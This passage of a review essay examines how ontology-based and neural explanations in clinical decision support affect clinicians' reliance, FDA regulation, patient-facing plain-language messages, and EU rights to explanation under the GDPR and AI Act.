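Some clinicians did better with explanations and others did worse. One participant agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% after. Another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages. None of the factors the researchers tested, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more, but a hospital could identify these clinicians only by having them try the system.

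Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. For each image, they checked whether the model or the clinician's unaided estimate was closer to the truth, and whether the clinician had relied on the model accordingly. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions without explanations and 69.2% with them (*p* = 0.3).

With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. This is probably because following the model was usually the right choice (its average error was only 9.4 days) and because sonographers normally take measurements instead of judging age by eye. A less accurate model could produce the opposite pattern. Stated trust did not rise with explanations, and by the end participants were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

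The studies differ in whether the software used structured medical knowledge and whether the test could have revealed over-reliance.

| Study | Structured medical knowledge | Could over-reliance show? |
|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | ICD-9 hierarchy | No, because the advice was always right |
| *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* | Variables arranged by hand, no ontology | No, because nobody made a second diagnosis |
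| Sporsem and colleagues | None | Hardly, with nine infants and no reported outcomes |
| *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* | None | Partly, because some predictions were wrong |
| Nicolson and colleagues | None | Yes |

The test that measured over-reliance directly did not use an ontology. The test that used a medical hierarchy could not detect over-reliance, and neither can the published results of the TxGNN pilot, which used a knowledge graph. A better experiment would give clinicians both right and wrong advice, and compare explanations made with an ontology, explanations made without one, and no explanation.

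### What reaches the screen in hospitals

Participants in these experiments had one task and often worked alone. They took about 20 seconds per image in the ultrasound study and about two minutes per patient with AICare. A physician who gets an allergy alert is in the middle of writing an order and may have a patient waiting.

The FDA's guidance on decision support software mentions alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, sets of standard orders for a condition, summaries of patient data and reference information. Most decision support in hospitals looks nothing like a graph or a tree of inferences, and the explanation in an alert is usually a single line of text.

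Predictive AI was still rare in the wards when Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians for their 2024 paper, and all 11 said their work involved very little AI-based decision support. Radiology had more than 200 AI products on the European market, but few were in regular use, and most of those products outlined or measured things in images instead of predicting an outcome. AI has spread quickly since then, so the interviews are better evidence of what clinicians worry about than of what they use today. Some of the interviewees were uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision that AI had influenced, even if they trusted it.

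AICare is an exception, since the hospitals in the study have built it into their daily work. Its clinicians can open the exact value behind each point on the curve, the history of each measurement and a comparison with other patients. They can see, for example, that a patient's albumin fell as the predicted risk rose, but none of these views shows how the network calculated the risk from the patient's data. Several participants found the graph cluttered when it showed many measurements at once, and a chief physician described the language model's advice as "boilerplate".

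The best figures from routine practice measure whether physicians follow alerts, not whether they read the explanations. In the trial of potassium warnings, physicians in every group followed fewer than one in five alerts. They may have read the explanations and correctly decided that the warnings did not apply, so the low rate does not show that they ignored the text.

A hospital could separate these possibilities by recording whether the physician opened the explanation, how long it stayed open and what the physician did next. AICare's screen recordings are close to this, but they come from study sessions with a researcher in the room. Without such records, nobody can tell whether physicians open the traces available to them.

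### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, an explanation can affect how the government regulates the software. The FDA published its current guidance on decision support in January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. Software is not a medical device, and so escapes the FDA's rules for devices, if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
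2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let them "independently review the basis for such recommendations".

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The ultrasound model and the cerebral palsy model would fail the first criterion, however good their explanations, because they analyse medical images. So would software that uses an ontology to explain a chest X-ray.

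For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers use the software or its labelling to describe the intended use, the intended patients, the data the software needs, and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out what is known and unknown, according to an article in the National Law Review.

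The allergy alert shows how far an ontology trace would satisfy this.

| What the physician should be able to review | What the trace supplies |
|---|---|
| Facts about the patient | The order and the allergy entry |
| The basis of the recommendation | The rule, and the statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin |
| What is unknown | Nothing, unless the record states that nobody has tested the allergy |
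| Intended use and patients | Nothing |
| How developers built and validated the software | Nothing |

The trace therefore covers the most important part of the criterion, because a physician can check each fact and step and reach an independent view. Labelling can describe the intended use and the validation, which are the same for every patient, but not what is unknown about a particular patient. A trace doesn't normally show this either, because it contains only the statements that led to the conclusion. The CKG Clinical Explanation Engine, which labels each piece of evidence as available, partial or missing, comes closer to what the FDA wants on this point. Links from each rule to its guideline, as in G-Prov, would also let the physician review the medical evidence behind the rule.

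The FDA does not require an ontology. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to regulate such software as a device if it meets the other criteria, and the example does not specify what kind of model the software uses. A developer could describe a neural network's inputs, purpose and validation in plain language. It is less clear whether that description would let a physician review the basis for one patient's result. A rule from a surrogate model would not be enough, because the network does not use that rule.

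In the same example, software would remain a device if it predicted a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. According to another article in the National Law Review, the FDA now considers under the fourth criterion how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. Long traces are a disadvantage here because a physician can review the five statements behind an allergy alert before signing an order, but not a proof with dozens of steps.

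The fourth criterion concerns what developers intend the software to make possible, so they don't have to show that physicians actually review anything. In the Doctor XAI trial, healthcare staff could see the stated reasons for each prediction, and many changed their estimates, but the trial did not establish whether they had checked those reasons first.

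## What patients see and understand

The FDA's guidance covers what health professionals can review, and an allergy alert appears on the physician's screen. If Anna's physician reads the alert and prescribes azithromycin, Anna may hear only "You're allergic to penicillin, so I'm giving you something else." An explanation can also reach her through a patient portal, letter, app or chatbot, and the route affects how much of the ontology she sees.

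| Route | What Anna gets | What is left of the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A spoken reason | Whatever the physician repeats |
| Portal or letter | An entry such as "allergy to penicillin" | The name of a concept, usually without its relations |
| App that fills in templates | Sentences built from concepts and relations | Names and relations, in words somebody chose in advance |
| Chatbot | Text from a language model | Perhaps some facts, but Anna can't tell whether they came from a graph |

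Anna is less likely than her physician to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so she can learn more from the ontology than her physician can. But a portal that lists only the name of her allergy doesn't show her that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

### Plain words for medical concepts

Developers have mostly tried to help patients by replacing medical words with familiar ones. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a hierarchy of the abnormal features that diseases can cause, and many of its terms have plain-language synonyms. The HPO team (2016) gave the example of a patient who knows they are "color-blind" but has never heard of dyschromatopsia. The team had about 5,000 plain-language terms by then. A later announcement, *Nature Genetics Paper on layperson vocabulary* (2018), gives "large skull" for macrocephaly and says medical terminology can make it hard for patients to understand their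 own charts.

Software can swap a clinical term for a plain one because it can store a concept as an identifier instead of a word. For example, PubDictionaries (2024), a website that hosts word lists, includes three names for the HPO concept HP:0001598: "koilonychia", "concave nail" and "spoon-shaped nails". A program that has recorded HP:0001598 can print "koilonychia" for a doctor and "spoon-shaped nails" for a patient. Unlike abstraction, which moves to a broader concept, this swap keeps the same concept, so a true sentence should stay true.

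That depends on the names being equivalent. The same list has "abnormal nail morphology" and "nail disease" under one identifier, but a nail that grew back crooked after an injury has an abnormal shape without being diseased. A program that picked the second name could alarm a patient for no reason.

Many concepts also had no plain name to swap in. *Expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) knowledge base and resources* gives three coverage figures from about 2018:

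- 36% of HPO terms had at least one lay synonym.
- 60% of the links between diseases and their features pointed to a term that had one.
- 89% of the diseases had at least one feature with a lay synonym.

The second figure is higher than the first because the terms with lay names are linked to more diseases. The third looks best but is the least relevant to an explanation, since a disease with 20 features counts even if only one has a lay name. If an explanation cited five features, each with an independent 60% chance of having a lay name, only about 8% of such explanations could be entirely in plain language (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). These figures are old, and current coverage may be higher or lower. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (2024) reports 2,239 new terms since the team's previous report and translations into ten languages.

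Vasilevsky, Foster, Engelstad and colleagues designed the vocabulary described in *Plain-language medical vocabulary for precision diagnosis* (2018) mainly so that patients could describe themselves. A patient with a rare disease might choose "spoon-shaped nails" from a menu, which only requires recognising the phrase, and software could then compare that concept with the features of known diseases.

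*Enhancing the Human Phenotype Ontology for Use by the Layperson* describes how the curators turned medical terms into lay ones, such as "femur" into "thigh bone", and looked for further synonyms on sites like Wikipedia and the Mayo Clinic's. They reviewed one another's work, asked clinical experts when necessary, and searched Google for each lay term to check that people used it and that it led to the right medical term. These searches don't show what patients take a term to mean, and the curators said it was hard to decide how best to validate the synonyms.

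Familiar words may still mislead patients or tell them too little. Many people take "color-blind" to mean seeing no colour at all, but most people with a colour vision deficiency see some colours and confuse others. A parent who reads "large skull" will understand both words but won't know how large the head has to be to count, or whether it matters. A patient can picture "spoon-shaped nails" but won't learn from the term that they can be a sign of iron deficiency, which is probably what the patient would most like to know.

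The word "penicillin" doesn't need replacing for Anna, because it is already an everyday word, even if she thinks it names a single drug.

Researchers could test whether replacing a medical term with a lay term helps by showing some patients the medical term and others the lay term, then asking both groups what they would do next. None of the tests of ontology and graph systems described so far included questions like this for patients, not even the test of KPI, which works from patients' own words.

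### How an app builds a message

*A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, by Dragoni and Donadello in the *Semantic Web* journal, describes software that goes beyond swapping words and uses several ontologies to write a whole message for a patient. The example is a digital assistant that monitors what people with a diet-related chronic disease eat. The software uses three sources to build an "explanation graph", which holds the information it needs for the message.

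A patient photographs a meal, and a neural network identifies the dish. Manually defined links connect its ingredients to concepts in an ontology, such as "cold cuts". The patient's guidelines allow two portions of cold cuts a week, and this patient has had five, so the software adds a "violation" to the graph.

Next it adds public knowledge. HeLiS, an ontology of food and healthy living, supplies the fact that cold cuts contain animal fats and salt. Other public sources link eating too many cold cuts to cardiovascular disease.

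The last source is the patient's private health record. It shows their age and that they have hypertension, which the software classifies as a cardiovascular disease.

A template program then turns the graph into text. The feedback part reports the violation, the argument gives the consequences, and the suggestion offers an alternative. For this patient it produces:

| Part | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
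| Feedback | "This week you consumed too much (5 portions of a maximum 2) cold cuts." | The recorded meals and the patient's guideline |
| Argument | Cold cuts "contain animal fats and salt that can cause cardiovascular diseases." | Public knowledge |
| Argument, continued | "People over 60 years old are particularly at risk." | Public knowledge, chosen to fit the patient |
| Suggestion | "Next time try with some fresh fish." | A search for suitable alternatives |

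The program chooses "drink" or "eat" to suit the food, and a verb tense to suit the period. Before suggesting an alternative, it checks the patient's profile and other goals. It won't suggest fish to a vegetarian, or cheese instead of meat to someone who is trying to eat less cheese. It also avoids repeating a recent suggestion.

The feedback is a short rule trace that accurately reports why the software sent the message, which is that five is more than two. But it doesn't explain how the software arrived at five. If the network mistook smoked salmon for ham, the patient would be told, with no caveat, that they had eaten cold cuts. To keep the example simple, Dragoni and Donadello don't consider whether the network classified the photograph correctly. Adding a line such as "We counted Tuesday's lunch as ham" would let the patient catch the mistake.

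The argument includes the reason for the guideline, which is an advance on MYCIN's bare traces, but its wording may overstate the evidence. Dragoni and Donadello write of extracting possible "correlations" between foods and diseases, and the template turns these into "can cause". They chose the verb to stress the negative side of the food. In messages that encourage a food, the template says that it "is rich in" a nutrient that "helps". The verb therefore depends on whether the message encourages or discourages the food, and a weak association would get the same verb as a well-established cause.

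The program also checks past messages when it chooses an argument, so that patients don't keep reading the same one. A patient who eats the same amount of cold cuts in two different weeks could therefore see a different reason each time. The variety may keep patients reading, but they can't assume that the reason on the screen is the most important one.

### What the message leaves out

The software prepares different messages for clinicians and patients. The clinician's version contains medical information about the patient's behaviour, including possible severe consequences. The patient's version omits some medical detail and may add persuasive text. In the example, the message mentions the patient's age group but not their hypertension, although the graph contains both and the hypertension is a more personal reason to cut down on salt.

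To protect privacy, the designers can attach access rules to individual parts of the graph. Before the program writes a phrase based on the hypertension entry, it checks whether the reader may see that entry, and leaves the phrase out if not. A caregiver without permission would read about cold cuts and salt but not about the diagnosis. This is a good use of an ontology because the rule applies to the concept, so it covers every sentence the program might build from it. If a language model wrote the text, somebody would have to check it for the same information worded differently.

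Leaving a diagnosis out of a caregiver's message protects the patient, but leaving it out of the patient's own message needs a different justification. In both cases, the reader can't tell from the text that anything is missing.

Experts have to write the templates, model the users and link the network's outputs to concepts, and Dragoni and Donadello call this manual work the main bottleneck. They still prefer templates in medicine because developers keep full control over the text.

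### The Key to Health trial

In a project called Key to Health, Dragoni and Donadello tested the messages for 49 days with 120 users of a mobile app. Ninety-two users received the full messages. The other 28 received only short alerts, such as a notice that they had drunk 300 ml of fruit juice when the maximum was 200 ml. The researchers counted how often each group broke the diet rules, which applied to a single meal, a day or a week.

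| Rules | Fall in violations, full messages | Fall in violations, short alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Per meal | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| Per day | 62.2% | 42.0% |
| Per week | 40.1% | 6.7% |

The full messages did better on all three, and by the fourth week the group receiving them averaged 14.0 violations of the weekly rules, compared with 17.0 in the other group (*p* = 0.004). The researchers did not assign users to the groups at random, so the larger group may have been more motivated to change from the start. They also checked repeatedly for the first day or week on which the groups differed significantly, which makes a chance difference easier to find. It is somewhat reassuring that the gap tended to widen over time.

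If the difference is real, it could have several causes, because the full messages added suggestions, more varied wording and an argument about consequences to what the short alerts contained. A user might have eaten less ham because the message proposed fish, even without reading the part about animal fats. Both groups' alerts relied on the same diet rules, so the trial compares two ways of writing messages rather than software with and without an ontology.

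The counts came from meals that users entered themselves. When a rule sets a maximum, users can lower their count either by eating less ham or by not recording the ham they eat, and a persuasive message might encourage either.

The trial measured users' behaviour but did not test their understanding. A user can follow the advice without knowing the reason for it, or understand the reason and still exceed the limit. A false argument could also reduce violations if it were frightening enough. A short quiz at the end could have asked users what the weekly limit was, why it existed and whether sliced turkey counted as a cold cut. The last question matters because the software classifies foods by its ontology, which may not match a user's idea of a cold cut. Dragoni and Donadello list validating explanation graphs with real users as future work.

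Reviews of explainable medical AI can easily miss studies like this one. The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues included studies with patients and with healthy people who wanted to know their risk of a disease, but excluded studies of systems that recommend general behaviour changes or suggest food to people without a specific condition.

### What European law entitles a patient to know

In the European Union, two laws can give a patient a right to an explanation. One is Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. Anna could use it to get a copy of her allergy entry. For automated decisions, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

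The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, interpreted that phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* in February 2025. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, an algorithm had judged a woman financially unreliable when she applied for a phone contract. The company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not explain the result, citing trade secrets among other defences. The court ruled that a person in her position may ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

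"Actually applied" is close to a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful to how the system reached its output, and "intelligible" means that the reader must be able to understand it. A justification in logical notation would be faithful, but the reader would not understand it. If a second program added a fluent medical reason to a black-box model's output, the reader would probably understand the reason, but it would probably not reflect how the model reached that output.

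This part of the GDPR rarely applies at the bedside, because it covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. When a physician reads an alert and chooses another antibiotic, the physician has made the decision. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

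Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which people take part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

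Most diagnostic software falls outside this right. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator, explains that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, while Annex III lists sensitive uses, including access to essential services. Article 86 mentions only Annex III. The European Commission's examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services* show where the line falls in healthcare:

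| System | Under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assesses applications for healthcare and flags some for closer examination | Yes |
| Checks who is eligible for an invitation to breast screening | Yes |
| Prioritises emergency patients without making a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Identifies people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | No |
| Checks health insurance claims after treatment | No |

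Under Article 86, a patient could ask why software put them at the back of an emergency department queue, but not why a medical device classified their scan as normal.

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, does not postpone Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which lists the EU's July 2026 changes to the Act, lists no change to Article 86. But patients will probably struggle to use the right before 2 December 2027, because it depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which apply only from that date. For AI in medical devices, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms, but they do not bring those devices under Article 86.

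Suppose that in 2028 a public health service uses a rule-based program to assess applications for allergy testing. A case handler turns Anna down after the program recommends refusal. The program's trace shows that the service funds tests for patients with a recorded severe reaction, and that Anna's record lists only hives. A plain-language version of the trace would cover the main elements of the decision if the case handler relied on nothing else. It would also help Anna, who might remember an ambulance trip that nobody recorded and could challenge the refusal.

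The trace would not describe the program's role in the procedure. The case handler may have read Anna's file and agreed with the recommendation, or may have clicked "refuse" without opening it. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, and the ontology contains nothing about what the case handler did, so the health service would have to record it. BEUC, a campaigning organisation, argues that an explanation should let people recognise a lack of effective human oversight so that they can complain about it, but this reading goes further than the article's text.
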